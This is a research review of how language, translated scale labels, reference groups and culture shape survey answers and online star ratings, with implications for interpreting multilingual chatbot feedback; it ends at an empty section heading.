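The findings conflict partly because the studies measured different things. Harzing measured fence-sitting, or how often people chose the midpoint, while de Langhe and colleagues, in most of their experiments, measured the average strength of an emotion on a scale from none to a lot. A stronger rating on such a scale isn't necessarily more extreme. In the chocolate test, the second-language average of 3.36 was closer to the midpoint of 4 than the native-language average was. The findings conflict directly only on scales that run from negative to positive, such as the love–hate scale for the armchair.

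Two differences between the experiments probably explain the remaining conflict. Harzing's students rated agreement and importance, which are not emotional words, so there was little reason for the scale to feel weaker in English. They also had to interpret whole sentences about values and work. De Langhe and colleagues' students mostly rated pictures, a film or an experience on scales with simple labels, and nearly all of them were in degree programs taught at least partly in English, so they had less reason to be unsure. On the "well made" scale, they were no more cautious in English than in Dutch.

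A second language should therefore strengthen ratings when the question is emotional and easy to understand, and weaken them when the question is unemotional and the rater is unsure of its meaning. This is an inference from separate experiments, since neither team varied emotional wording and fluency together. It is also unclear what happens when someone with limited English answers an emotional question, because the two effects would work against each other.

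### Translated labels

Translating the scale lets everyone answer in their native language, but the translated labels may not be equally strong. Harzing and colleagues cite a study that measured the strength of rating words. In English, "good" scored 74 and "very good" 87, while the Japanese equivalents scored 91 and 101. The Japanese word for "good" was stronger than the English "very good", so a Japanese customer who avoids it may be no stricter than an American who avoids "very good".

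However, people may choose a stronger label more often than a weaker one if the stronger one is more familiar. Weijters, Geuens and Baumgartner (2013), in *The Effect of Familiarity with the Response Category Labels on Item Response*, compared two Dutch labels, "sterk eens" (strongly agree) and "volledig eens" (completely agree). Dutch speakers considered the second label stronger and much more common in everyday speech. The researchers then had 218 people rate 16 unrelated statements. People chose an end point 4.4 times on average when the ends were labelled "completely" and 3.1 times when they were labelled "strongly". The researchers think a familiar phrase is easier to process and therefore feels more like the right answer.

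The researchers repeated the test with 982 English and French speakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and France, using six end labels in each language. People again chose end points with familiar labels more often, while a label's strength had no significant effect. Familiarity explained 14% of the variation in end-point answers across the combinations of region and label.

Weijters and colleagues then analyzed a survey of 13,520 people in 17 European regions, each a combination of country and language. To estimate how familiar each end label was, they divided its Google hits by those for the same label without the intensifying word (for example, "strongly agree" by "agree") and took the logarithm. This measure explained 46% of the regional differences in how often people chose the end points over the neighboring options. German speakers, for example, had a more familiar phrase for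 "completely agree" than Dutch speakers and gave more end-point answers. The analysis covered only 17 regions and did not control for culture, so the 46% may include the effect of cultural differences that coincide with label familiarity. Still, some of what looks like a national response style could come from how the labels were translated.

Labels can also change which characteristics seem related to high ratings. In the Dutch experiment, older people agreed more strongly that they avoided high-cholesterol food. Agreement rose by 0.34 points for each additional ten years of age with the "completely" labels, but by only 0.15 with the "strongly" labels. The researchers had picked the statement most closely related to age, so this is an illustration and not a typical result. A reward model trained on scores from several languages could similarly learn, wrongly, that a feature of an answer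 matters more to one group because people choose the end labels on that group's scale more readily.

The labels between the midpoint and the ends matter too. Villar (2009), in *Agreement answer scale design for multilingual surveys*, studied the International Social Survey Programme, which asks the same questions in many countries. Some translations of its scale had plain "agree" and "disagree" as the second and fourth options, while others added a word, as in "somewhat agree". In data from more than 40 countries, extreme responding was higher where the translation included the extra word. People who simply agree probably find "somewhat" too weak and choose "strongly agree" instead. Acquiescence didn't differ, and Villar found no support for her prediction that midpoint responding would fall. On eight attitude questions, the options with the extra word were also less informative about people's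 underlying attitudes. Countries weren't assigned their translations at random, so this evidence is weaker than an experiment, but it shows how one extra word in a translated feedback form might change ratings in a way that looks like a difference in satisfaction.

### Chatbot users who write in English

None of these experiments involved a chatbot, so applying their results to one requires some inference. A chatbot user may read an answer in one language and the feedback prompt in another before rating. De Langhe and colleagues tested a similar situation with advertisements. They showed 155 Dutch speakers ads in Dutch and English and had them rate how emotional the ads were from 1 to 9, on either a Dutch or an English scale.

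| | Dutch ads | English ads |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch scale | 4.55 | 4.10 |
| English scale | 4.91 | 4.66 |

Ads seemed less emotional in English, but the English scale raised the ratings. These effects nearly cancelled when both the ad and the scale were in English, leaving a difference of 0.11 from the all-Dutch version. The largest gap, 0.81, was between the two versions in which the ad and the scale were in different languages.

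If the same happens with chatbots, people who use the app in their native language but get answers in English will give the lowest emotional ratings. This could happen to people who choose to write in English, and to those whose chatbot answers in the wrong language, as Meta's did with Hindi speakers. Ratings will be highest when the answer is in the person's native language and the feedback prompt is in English. A developer could then mistake an effect of the app's language for a difference in how warm the answers are.

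The wording of the rating question should also matter. When asked in English "Did you love this answer?", second-language users might give stronger ratings than native speakers who liked the answer equally. "Was this answer accurate?" shouldn't have this effect, but users with weaker English may be unsure how to judge a technical answer and so choose the midpoint or skip the rating.

Sorting feedback by conversation language won't separate native from second-language speakers, because both groups have conversations in English. De Langhe and colleagues suggest adjusting for people's native language when researchers can't translate the scale, but warn that the effect probably varies with fluency and that the native language is often unknown. If Harzing's results also apply here, feedback from English conversations will make users in different countries look more alike than they are.

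Pairwise comparisons remove the scale and its labels, but not every effect of language. Harzing and colleagues also asked students to rank their three preferred solutions to management problems. When students answered in English instead of their native language, the statistic for differences between countries was 31% lower, almost the same reduction as for 7-point ratings. The reduction was significant for only 25% of the solutions, compared with 69% of the ratings, so the researchers consider ranking more resistant to language. People comparing two chatbot answers in a second language could still miss a difference in tone or nuance that they would notice in their first language.

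### Thumbs, hearts and faces

Icons could solve the translation problem if people everywhere understood them the same way. De Langhe and colleagues asked 132 students at a Dutch university to rate the happiness and sadness in the animated film from 0 to 4. Without icons, the average was 2.04 on Dutch scales and 2.52 on English ones. When the researchers added happy and sad faces of increasing intensity, the averages were 2.22 and 2.21. Circles in deepening shades of red also removed the gap between the two languages in a similar experiment.

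These icons worked because they showed how strong each point on the scale was, regardless of its verbal label. A thumbs-up button doesn't show degrees of strength. It expresses approval rather than a particular emotion, and people have to learn what the gesture means. Weijters and colleagues doubt that any symbol could express degrees of agreement without a verbal explanation, which would bring back the translation problem. A heart is more like the faces, but if it is also labelled "Love" in the menu, second-language users might send it more freely than native speakers.

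The students in these experiments also attended the same university and mostly shared a culture, so the results don't show that people in different countries understand an icon in the same way. If a thumbs-up meant "thanks, I've read it" in one country and "excellent" in another, raters in the first country would give more of them for the same answers. Checking the translation wouldn't reveal the problem, because the button looks identical in both countries.

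## When a difference in ratings is an error and when it is information

Researchers disagree about whether correcting ratings from different countries before comparing them removes an error or discards part of what people meant. A correction seems sensible if people in two countries can mean different things when they press the same button.

### The argument for correcting ratings

The argument for removing response styles from a comparison between groups has three premises:

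1. The groups have the same opinion of what they are rating.
2. Only their use of the scale makes them look different.
3. Researchers can estimate the difference in scale use independently of the opinions.

If all three are true, the ratings should match, and removing the estimated difference makes them match. A weaker version of the argument is that opinions may differ, and only the part of the gap that comes from the scale should be removed. This is more realistic, but it depends entirely on how well that part is estimated.

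Researchers can't observe opinions directly, so they usually have to assume that two groups agree. Mõttus, Allik and colleagues (2012) point out in *The Effect of Response Style on Self-Reported Conscientiousness Across 20 Countries* that people in some countries may really have more of a personality trait, or vary more in it, and so have good reason to choose the ends of a scale. Similarly, a chatbot that alternated between excellent and useless answers in one language would get extreme ratings even from moderate raters.

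Scale use is also hard to estimate independently. Researchers can count end-point answers across unrelated questions, but many surveys don't contain enough unrelated questions. They can instead subtract each person's average across all questions from that person's answers, but then someone who really is satisfied with everything looks the same as someone who is satisfied with nothing.

Fischer, Fontaine and colleagues (2009), in *An Examination of Acquiescent Response Styles in Cross-Cultural Research*, tested whether people in some countries agree more with statements regardless of content. They collected country averages on 18 measures, including anxiety, self-esteem, commitment to an employer and earlier indices of acquiescence. If a national habit of agreeing had a strong effect on all of them, countries with a high average on one measure should have had high averages on the others. The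 average correlation was only 0.096, which is statistically different from zero but very small. The figure is rough because real relations between the measures also affect it, such as the tendency of anxious people to have low self-esteem. Still, it suggests that an estimate of acquiescence from one questionnaire may be a poor correction for another.

The groups may use the scale in the same way but judge by different standards, in which case the remaining premise, that they differ only in how they use the scale, is false.

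### The reference-group effect

People judge against the standard that is usual around them, so the same rating can stand for different levels. *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* (Heine, Lehman and colleagues, 2002) illustrates this reference-group effect with height. Suppose men average 5 feet 8 inches in one country and 6 feet in another. A man of 5 feet 9 in the first country feels fairly tall, while a man of 5 feet 11 in the second feels fairly short. If both rated their own height, the shorter man would give the higher rating. The effect can shrink, hide or even reverse a real difference between countries. Correcting for extreme or midpoint responding wouldn't help, because neither man uses the scale in an unusual way.

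Heine and colleagues suspected that this effect was hiding a cultural difference. Scholars in many fields describe East Asians as more collectivist than North Americans, but questionnaires often don't show this difference. Of 76 published comparisons, 42 pointed in the expected direction and 34 in the opposite one, which is consistent with chance. The researchers then asked 14 university specialists on Japan about a standard questionnaire on independence and interdependence, or how far people see themselves as separate from others or tied to them. The specialists tended to see the expected difference between Japanese and North Americans on all 23 statements.

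Next, the researchers gave the questionnaire to 27 Canadians who had taught English in Japan and 68 Japanese exchange students in Canada. Each person answered three versions. When the questions named no comparison group, the Canadians rated themselves as more independent, but the groups didn't differ significantly in interdependence. When people compared themselves with the other nationality, the Canadians rated themselves as clearly more independent and less interdependent, as expected. When people compared themselves with others from their own country, the difference in independence disappeared and the Canadians rated themselves as more interdependent than the Japanese did.

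These answers could have reflected stereotypes about the two countries, so the researchers also compared people within each country, using questions that didn't mention a comparison group. European-Canadians were more independent and less interdependent than Asian-Canadians, and Japanese who had spent time in the West differed in the same way from those who hadn't. But Canadians as a whole scored higher than Japanese on both scales. Canadians may have scored higher on both because they tend to agree more with statements in general, but their lead should still have been larger on independence, and it was not significantly larger.

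*Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) quotes an example from the economist Amartya Sen. Kerala has the highest literacy and longevity of any Indian state, but its people report the most illness. Reported illness is among the lowest in Bihar, where medical care is poor and lives are shorter. Americans report even more illness than Keralans. People with better care may expect better health, or may be more likely to recognize an illness. Using these reports to decide where doctors are needed would favor Kerala over Bihar, even though Bihar has the greater need.

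Other evidence suggests that the reference group effect is less common than Heine and colleagues feared. *What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?* (Kusano and Jami, 2025) used three large international datasets to compare people's ratings of their own social and economic status with national wealth. If people compared themselves only with their compatriots, a country's average rating should be unrelated to its wealth. Instead, the two were strongly correlated, with people in richer countries rating themselves higher. Kusano and Jami conclude that "middle class" means much the same to most people everywhere.

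This rules out an effect strong enough to erase differences in self-rated status, but a weaker effect could still have shrunk them. The result also may not apply to ratings of chatbots, because people often know whether their country is rich or poor, but few know how well a chatbot answers in languages they don't speak. Heine and colleagues expected the effect to vary by question, and to be weaker when the answer options are concrete, such as "at least twice a day".

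### Anchoring vignettes

King and colleagues developed a method that can reveal both different standards and different uses of the scale. An anchoring vignette is a description of a fixed case that everyone rates. Because the case is the same for everyone, differences in its ratings reveal differences between the raters. The method has three steps:

1. People rate themselves. In one example, they say how much influence they have over the government, from 1 (no say at all) to 5 (unlimited say).
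2. They rate several fictional people on the same scale, usually five to seven, in random order. In this example, all of the fictional people lack clean water. Alison supports an opposition candidate who has promised to fix the problem and seems certain to win. Imelda is collecting signatures for a petition. Moses can't vote and suffers in silence.
3. Researchers find where each person's self-rating falls among that person's own ratings of the vignettes.

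The table shows two invented respondents who both chose 3 for themselves.

| Respondent | Moses | Imelda | Alison | Self | Position of the self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | Level with Alison |
| B | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | Between Moses and Imelda |

The original ratings suggest that A and B have equal influence, but the vignettes suggest that A feels as powerful as someone whose candidate is about to win and B feels less powerful than someone with a petition. Three vignettes give seven possible positions, from below Moses to above Alison, and researchers compare these positions instead of the original ratings. King and colleagues also offer a statistical model that makes the surveys cheaper. Mõttus and colleagues note that only some respondents in each country need to rate the vignettes.

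The method rests on two assumptions. Vignette equivalence means everyone understands a vignette the same way, apart from random error. This would fail if some people thought the question was about influence through elections and others thought it was about personal connections. Response consistency means each person uses the scale the same way for the vignettes and for the real case. This would fail if people who felt inferior to the fictional characters required more influence of themselves than of the characters before choosing "a lot of say".

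When the assumptions hold, the correction can overturn a result. *A Hard Test of Individual Heterogeneity in Response Scale Usage* describes data from King and colleagues in which citizens of a non-democratic state rated their own political influence higher than citizens of a democracy did. The difference proved spurious once the researchers corrected for differences in how people used the scale.

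### Conscientiousness in 20 countries

Conscientiousness is the personality trait of being orderly, responsible and self-controlled. More conscientious individuals usually are wealthier and live longer, yet people in richer countries with longer life expectancies rate themselves as less conscientious on average. To investigate why, Mõttus and colleagues used data from 2,965 students in 22 samples from 20 countries. The students rated themselves on six aspects of conscientiousness, then used the same five-point scales to rate 30 fictional people described in vignettes. Each aspect had five vignettes, ranging from very low to very high.

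An earlier analysis of these data, *Comparability of self-reported conscientiousness across 21 countries*, looked for a reference-group effect, in which students in a country with strict standards would rate both themselves and the fictional people low. Average self-ratings and average ratings of the fictional people were not consistently related across samples, so there was little sign of the effect.

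Mõttus and colleagues then measured how extreme the vignette ratings were, using the share of 1s and 5s among all answers except the midpoint. Students in Hong Kong, South Korea, Germany and Japan gave the fewest extreme ratings. Those in several African countries, Malaysia, the Philippines, Poland and the Chinese city of Changchun gave the most. Hong Kong scored lowest and Changchun highest, so a single correction for China would not have worked. Translation can't explain all the differences, because some samples that used the same translation, such as Hong Kong and Beijing, also differed.

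Samples that rated the vignettes more extremely also rated themselves as more conscientious, with a correlation of 0.70. Nearly all average self-ratings were above the midpoint, so a habit of choosing the ends of the scale would tend to raise them.

The researchers used regression to remove the part of the self-ratings that extreme and midpoint responding could predict. This hardly changed the order of individual students, whose original and corrected scores correlated at 0.98. The order of the 22 samples changed much more, with a correlation of 0.68. Hong Kong rose 11 places, Germany eight and South Korea seven, while Malaysia and Changchun each fell seven. The correlation between conscientiousness and national income per person weakened from −0.71 to −0.33, and the correlation with life expectancy from −0.65 to −0.26. Neither corrected correlation was statistically significant.

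Mõttus and colleagues consider the corrected results more plausible but can't prove that those results are more accurate. Extreme responding was more common in poorer countries, so removing everything it predicted would have weakened the link between self-ratings and wealth even if the original self-ratings had been correct. They also acknowledge that living among highly conscientious people might cause students to rate others more extremely. To settle the question, they would need a measure of conscientiousness that doesn't depend on ratings, and they know of no good one for comparing countries.

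### Style as a way of communicating

Some researchers think the way people use a scale is part of what they are saying. Smith's *Acquiescent response bias as an aspect of cultural communication style* links the tendency to agree to how people in a culture communicate. *Response Styles and Personality Traits* compares the general response style to a volume button that amplifies or moderates people's answers.

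The evidence in that paper comes from a personality questionnaire completed by 113,480 working adults in 39 countries. They chose which statements in a small group were most and least like them, so there was no rating scale with end points or a midpoint to prefer. Countries where people gave amplified answers in other surveys scored as more competitive and as less modest, less caring and less democratic on this questionnaire. The researchers conclude that response style partly expresses real personality differences, and that correcting for it would remove some of those differences from the data.

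With 32 traits tested against five measures of response style, some correlations would have appeared by chance. Competitiveness still predicted response style in a second analysis that controlled for development and individualism, but this analysis reused the same surveys and country personality scores. If competitive people do express themselves more forcefully, a competitive person who chooses 5 doesn't necessarily like a product more than a restrained person who chooses 4.

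Whether to correct for response style depends on what the developer wants to know. A habit of restrained rating is an error if the developer wants to find the language in which a chatbot's answers most need improvement, but it may be useful information if the developer is deciding how enthusiastic the chatbot should sound in the raters' language. Researchers can also treat style as meaningful and still correct for it. Smith, Vignoles and colleagues linked response styles to how people in different cultures see themselves, but still recommended that researchers estimate and control for them.

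Psychologists are having a similar debate about measurement invariance, the requirement that a questionnaire measure the same thing in the same way in every group. *The Mismeasure of Culture* (2025) argues that strict versions of this requirement can hide meaningful differences between countries. A reply, *The mismeasure of comparability*, agrees that researchers shouldn't use invariance to decide whether a comparison is allowed, but questions how much they can learn by correlating country scores with outside indices. That doubt also applies to Kusano and Jami's comparison of self-rated status with national wealth.

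### A small language with low ratings

Suppose 80% of a chatbot's ratings are thumbs-up in most languages, but only 60% in a language with few speakers. With 10 ratings in that language, the margin of error is about 30 percentage points, so the gap could easily be chance. With 1,000 ratings, the margin is about 3 points, and the gap needs another explanation. Speakers of that language may be stricter raters, the answers they get may be worse, or dissatisfied users may be more likely to leave ratings.

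The number of clicks only hints at why speakers of the small language give a low share of thumbs-up. If they rate as often as everyone else, the cause could be either stricter rating or worse answers. If they rate less often, satisfied users may be staying silent, but strict raters who leave merely adequate answers unrated could produce the same numbers.

The developer needs data from outside the feedback buttons. The table shows what three tests would find if only one explanation were true.

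| Test | Strict raters | Worse answers | Mainly dissatisfied users respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers check a random sample of answers | As good as in other languages | Worse than in other languages | As good as in other languages |
| A random sample of users rate their latest answer, and nearly all reply | Low ratings | Low ratings | Normal ratings |
| The same sample rate fixed examples of good and bad answers | Low ratings | Normal ratings | Normal ratings |

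The fixed examples work like anchoring vignettes and depend on the same assumptions. If a good English answer becomes clumsy in translation, speakers of the small language will be right to rate it lower, but the developer will mistake them for strict raters. Native speakers should therefore write or edit the examples. Users might also judge an example in a survey more leniently than an answer they need for work, which would violate the assumption of response consistency.

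Heine and colleagues recommend comparing different conditions within one culture, which avoids some of these problems. The developer could randomly assign half of the speakers to rate the chatbot's own answers and the other half to rate versions corrected by native editors. Random assignment makes the two halves about equally strict, so if the corrected versions get much better ratings, the original answers were at least part of the problem.

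Raters who dislike the chatbot's tone are easy to mistake for strict raters. If speakers of a language find its enthusiasm irritating, they will also give low ratings to fixed examples that are accurate but equally enthusiastic. Raising their scores to match everyone else's would discard a real preference. Asking them to choose between a restrained and an enthusiastic version of the same answer would reveal that preference.

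Because of the reference-group effect, the developer should also check languages with normal ratings. People who rarely find software in their language might be pleased with a mediocre chatbot and give 80% of its answers a thumbs-up, even though it often makes mistakes. Others who also use the chatbot in English might judge its answers in their own language against the better English ones. As with illness in Kerala and Bihar, the group that complains less could be getting the worse service.

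It is safer to check the answers before correcting the ratings. A developer who wrongly blames strict raters for low ratings will remove evidence of a real problem, and speakers of the small language will keep getting bad answers. Wrongly blaming the answers is less harmful, because the developer only spends money checking and improving answers that were already good.

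## Star ratings in online reviews and app stores

People who rate an app, a film or a hotel online mostly do so by choice, as chatbot users do, rather than because a researcher asked them to. Researchers can therefore use these ratings to test whether national differences also appear outside questionnaires. But online raters are less representative than survey respondents, because most customers leave no rating and those who do often loved or hated the product.

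### Comparing ratings of the same product

A country's average rating depends partly on what its people rate. Suppose users in two countries are equally strict, and in both countries games average 4.6 stars and banking apps 3.8. If games receive 80% of the ratings in the first country and 20% in the second, and banking apps receive the rest, the first country averages 4.44 stars and the second 3.96. The gap of almost half a star comes entirely from the mix of apps.

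Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing how different countries rate the same product. For each product, they subtract the average across countries from one country's rating. They then average these differences over all the products that country rated:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{|J_i|}\sum_{j \in J_i}\left(x_{ij} - \bar{x}_j\right)$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is country $i$'s average rating of product $j$, $\bar{x}_j$ is the average of all countries' ratings of it, and $J_i$ is the set of products that country $i$ rated. A country that rates three apps 0.5 stars above, 0.3 below and 0.1 above their averages scores 0.1. This score estimates the country's offset, meaning how high its people rate on average compared with people elsewhere.

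Comparing how strictly different language groups rate requires many products, because any one may be a special case. For example, opponents of the video game *The Last of Us Part II* flooded the review site Metacritic with hostile ratings. *Ideology-driven polarisation in online ratings* (2021) reports that the game's average score was 5.0 out of 10 in 51,120 English reviews, 6.0 in 3,419 reviews in Russian, Greek and eastern European languages, and 3.0 in 351 reviews in Asian languages. These gaps could reflect opinions of this game, general strictness, or the kind of person who chose to review it in their own language. Only ratings of other games could show whether the same groups are usually strict.

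People in different countries may have different experiences of the same product. The table lists five things that can vary.

| What varies | How it can change ratings of the same app |
|---|---|
| Local version | A clumsy translation or a missing feature lowers ratings in some countries. |
| Price | The same price is a larger share of income in a poorer country, so buyers may expect more. |
| Connection quality | Users with slow internet blame the app when it stalls. |
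| Prompts to rate | Ratings are higher where the app asks for them at a happy moment, such as after a win. |
| Who reviews | iPhone owners are a wealthy minority in some countries and a broad group in others. |

### App ratings in more than 100 countries

The largest comparison of this kind comes from appFigures, an app-analytics vendor. In an undated blog post, *Are Free Speech and App Store Ratings Related?*, the company applied the formula above to more than 220 million ratings from over 100 countries. It counted a country's rating of an app only if at least 30 users there had rated it. It also required each app to have ratings from at least seven countries, and each country to have rated more than 30 apps.

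Raters were most generous in Qatar (0.27 stars above average), Venezuela (0.26), the Dominican Republic (0.25), and Bulgaria and Ukraine (both 0.23). They were strictest in Finland (0.19 below average), France (0.17), Germany (0.15), and Sweden and the Netherlands (both 0.13). The United States was close to average (0.05 above).

The average app rating was 0.47 stars lower in Finland than in Qatar. Because most app ratings are at one end of the scale or the other, this gap could come from more angry users bothering to rate in Finland, rather than from Finns being stricter in general. Among the 20 popular apps that Kübler, Pauwels and colleagues (2018) studied in *App Popularity*, 76% of ratings were five stars and 12% were one star. If 12 more people in every 100 gave one star instead of five, a country's average would fall by 0.48 stars, enough to account for the whole gap.

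The geographic pattern resembles Harzing's survey results. appFigures found strict ratings in western and Nordic Europe and generous ones in Central America and the Andes. Most rich democracies were strict, as their lower acquiescence in surveys would suggest, but the United States was an exception. Japan was also on the strict side, but not among the five strictest countries, where Harzing's results might have placed it. The match can't show which response style is responsible, because acquiescence and extreme responding both raise an average that is already high.

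The company reports that the distribution of ratings differed significantly between countries for 88% of the apps. With so many ratings, even tiny differences can be statistically significant, so the sizes of the gaps matter more. The method may also understate some gaps, because it compares each country only with others that rated the same app. If an app's users are mainly in strict countries, their shared strictness lowers the app's average and doesn't show up in those countries' scores.

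To explain the differences, appFigures compared its scores with several global indices, including income per person, human development, inequality and press freedom. Press freedom fit best, accounting for 27% of the variation, and ratings were higher in countries with a less free press. The company suggests that people who censor themselves may be less critical even of a harmless app. Choosing the best of several indices somewhat overstates how well it fits, and countries with a free press also tend to be richer and have better internet connections.

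There is better evidence that legal threats affect reviews. The US Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 bars businesses from using contract clauses or legal threats to silence customers. According to INFORMS's *When Businesses Can't Silence Reviews, Consumers Tell the Truth, New Study Finds*, an analysis of more than 2 million Tripadvisor hotel reviews found that reviews became more negative and more detailed after the law took effect. But few people rating a mobile game would hold back for fear of a lawsuit, as a hotel guest might.

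### Do individualists give lower ratings?

In *User feedback in the app store*, Guzman, Oliveira and colleagues (2018) tested whether Hofstede's cultural dimensions predict app reviews. They analyzed 2,560 reviews from eight countries, covering seven free apps, and found that ratings, length and sentiment were among the features that correlated with dimensions such as individualism and power distance. But all the reviews were in English, which could have hidden some of the differences, as English questionnaires do.

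For *Does Culture Matter?*, a follow-up that added other languages, Fischer, Walczuch and Guzman (2021) collected 647,141 Apple App Store reviews written in Chinese, English, French, German and Spanish between September 2019 and March 2020. The reviews came from eight countries and covered 15 apps, including Netflix, TikTok and Google Maps. The results are based on a sample of 3,120 reviews, 390 from each country.

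Reviewers in the four individualist countries (the United States, Britain, France and Germany) gave lower ratings than those in the four collectivist ones (China, Singapore, Mexico and Pakistan). The difference was statistically significant but small, at about 0.18 stars (calculated from the reported test result and the standard deviation of 1.68 stars). Individualism accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in ratings. Uncertainty avoidance had no significant effect on the average rating.

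The direction of the gap fits the survey finding that people in less individualist countries agree more. But each group has only four countries, so any other difference between them could explain the gap. Fischer, Walczuch and Guzman mention income, education and distance, and note that most of the apps were Western and that iPhones are too expensive for many people. Connection quality is a particular problem in this sample. China blocks Facebook and YouTube, for example, so people there need a workaround to use two of the 15 apps.

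Written reviews varied more in sentiment in individualist countries than in collectivist ones. Ten annotators scored the reviews' sentiment from −2 to 2 without seeing the star ratings. The standard deviation was 1.54 in the United States and Britain, 1.32 in France and Germany, 1.24 in Mexico and Pakistan, and 1.10 in China and Singapore. The star ratings themselves were not significantly more spread out in the individualist countries. This fits the surveys, in which uncertainty avoidance predicted extreme responding better than individualism did, but the researchers didn't test whether uncertainty avoidance affected the spread of star ratings.

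Even a small difference in average ratings can affect whose problems a developer fixes. Some software for sorting app reviews treats low-rated ones as more urgent. Fischer, Walczuch and Guzman warn that such software would give lower priority to bugs reported in collectivist countries, where people give higher ratings. Among countries low in uncertainty avoidance, reviewers in the collectivist ones also sent a larger share of bug reports and other useful requests, so developers who rely on this software could miss some of the most useful reviews.

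The data from Kübler and colleagues suggest the opposite. They tracked 20 paid apps in 60 countries for 276 days in 2011 and 2012. Average ratings were higher in more individualist countries, with a correlation of 0.27, and in richer ones, with a correlation of 0.16. These are simple correlations that don't adjust for anything else. Prices and translations might explain the difference, since a paid app costs a larger share of income in a poorer country and may not be available in the local language. Updates can't explain it, because they reached every country at the same time.

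*Does culture affect evaluation expressions?* (Tsang and Prendergast, 2009) found that Chinese reviews of the same computer games contained fewer negative comments and gave higher scores than American ones. Scores also matched comments less closely in the Chinese reviews, so a high score was weaker evidence that the reviewer liked the details of the game. *The Roles of Culture in Online User Reviews* (Kusawat and Teerakapibal, 2023) found that, among Airbnb guests whose stays had fallen short of expectations by the same amount, individualists wrote more negatively than collectivists. This is stronger evidence of a difference in expression than a comparison of averages because it accounts for how disappointed the guests were.

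The difference between two language groups' ratings can reverse depending on the type of product. *Understanding the Impact of Culture in Assessing Helpfulness of Online Reviews* (2023) reports that 67.6% of Arabic hotel ratings were four or five stars, compared with more than 86% of English ones. For books, however, 38% of Arabic ratings were five stars, compared with 30.9% of English ones. Arabic and English reviewers may have rated different hotels and books, so these gaps may not reflect strictness alone. Still, a developer who raised all Arabic speakers' ratings to correct for the gap in hotel ratings would probably widen the gap in book ratings.

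Studies also disagree about which cultures write more detailed reviews. Fischer, Walczuch and Guzman found longer reviews in individualist countries, but *Hotel's online reviews and ratings* (2019), a study of a single Barcelona hotel, found more detailed reviews from collectivist guests. That study's 1,821 comments came from guests of 77 countries, an average of about 24 per country, so a few unusual guests could have a large effect. *Cross-cultural electronic word-of-mouth* (2023), a systematic review of cross-cultural research on online reviews, found that researchers in this field rarely repeat each other's work. This makes such conflicts hard to resolve.

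### American and Chinese film ratings

Films vary less between countries than apps do, apart from subtitles and dubbing. Koh, Hu and Clemons (2010), in *Do online reviews reflect a product's true perceived quality?*, took the 100 highest-ranked and 100 lowest-ranked films on IMDb and found the same titles on Douban, a similar Chinese site. They used only US users' ratings from IMDb, which has a ten-point scale, while Douban has a five-point scale.

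Americans gave the best films more top scores than Chinese raters did, but the Chinese average was slightly higher. The difference was much larger for the worst films. Most Americans gave them the lowest possible score, while Chinese ratings clustered around the middle. American ratings therefore varied more between good and bad films.

This resembles the American students' preference for end points in Chen and colleagues' survey. Scale length is an unlikely explanation, because the Americans had the longer scale, which should have made their ratings less extreme. The choice of films is a more serious problem. The bottom 100 were films that IMDb's users particularly disliked, so ratings on almost any other site would probably be less harsh. A fairer test would also start with Douban's worst films and look up their ratings on IMDb.

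A separate comparison partly avoids this problem because its films weren't chosen from a list of IMDb's favorites and least favorites. The researchers drew 1,000 random films from each site and kept those with an average rating near the middle of the scale, which left 92 from IMDb and 151 from Douban. The IMDb films had mostly very high and very low ratings, while the Douban ratings clustered in the middle. However, the films differed between the two sites. Price may also affect ratings. Koh and colleagues note that Chinese viewers downloaded many films for free, and a bad film may be less annoying when it costs nothing.

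To find out whether the extreme American ratings came from how people used the scale or from who chose to rate, the researchers then looked at a million ratings on MovieLens, a film recommendation site that requires users to rate at least 35 films. Its users have a reason to rate everything they have seen, including films they found only adequate. Their ratings had a single peak instead of clustering at both ends. This suggests that much of the extremeness on IMDb came from moderately satisfied people not leaving ratings, although MovieLens also had a different mix of films and users.

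The researchers asked Chinese students to rate films they had seen and compared the answers with ratings on Douban. The distributions looked similar and the averages didn't differ significantly, so they concluded that Chinese online ratings represent viewers who don't post ratings better than American ones do. The evidence for this is thin. Only 87 Chinese students took part, and about four-fifths of the 1,500 students invited, who included Singaporeans, didn't respond, which makes the survey a poor way to find out what people who stay silent think.

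The 212 Singaporean students who responded gave mostly moderate ratings even to the worst films. Two-thirds said they would rate a film online if they liked it very much, but only 29% would if it greatly disappointed them. There is no American figure for comparison, so this greater willingness to rate films they liked may not be specific to Singapore.

### The influence of earlier ratings

On many sites, people see other customers' ratings before they give their own. Hong, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Culture, Conformity, and Emotional Suppression*, found that Tripadvisor restaurant reviewers from collectivist cultures gave ratings closer to the existing average and expressed less emotion. They may have been influenced by the earlier ratings, or they may have chosen restaurants where customers' experiences vary less.

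*Culture and Social Influence* (Chaves, 2023) used Tripadvisor's rounding of average ratings to separate these explanations. The site displayed averages to the nearest half-star, so a restaurant averaging 4.24 showed 4 stars while one averaging 4.26 showed 4.5, although the two were probably almost equally good. If the next reviewer rates the second restaurant noticeably higher, the displayed rating is the likely cause.

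He applied this method to reviews from 2015 to 2019 by frequent Tripadvisor users. The restaurants were a random sample from one large city in each of 105 countries. Displaying an extra half-star raised the next rating by 0.1 stars when the reviewer came from one of the least individualist countries. The effect shrank as individualism increased and was not significant in the most individualist countries. Income and religion didn't explain the pattern. The pattern also appeared within Italy, where reviewers from regions that placed more value on conformity and obedience followed the displayed rating more closely.

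Individualists may be more responsive to recent ratings. Kim, Lee and Yoon (2022), in *Bringing culture into the picture*, examined Booking.com reviews of hotels whose recent ratings differed from their overall rating, and found that reviewers from individualist cultures were more likely than those from collectivist cultures to follow the recent ratings. New guests may match recent ratings because they notice the same real change, such as a renovation, so the researchers also ran an experiment that varied people's thinking style. They concluded that the cultural difference came from differences in how people think. Chaves measured the influence of the overall average, not which of two conflicting ratings people followed, so the two results don't contradict each other.

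Conformity makes ratings cluster around the average, which can look like moderate use of the scale. Its effect on differences between countries depends on which average people see. Tripadvisor shows everyone the same average, which should make countries' ratings more similar. In Kübler and colleagues' data, Apple's App Store showed each country its own average, so a few harsh early ratings could keep later ones low in that country alone. Thumbs-up buttons in a chat window normally show no average, so conformity is a poor guide to national differences in chatbot feedback, even though it is one of the best-supported findings about reviews.

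### How ratings sway buyers

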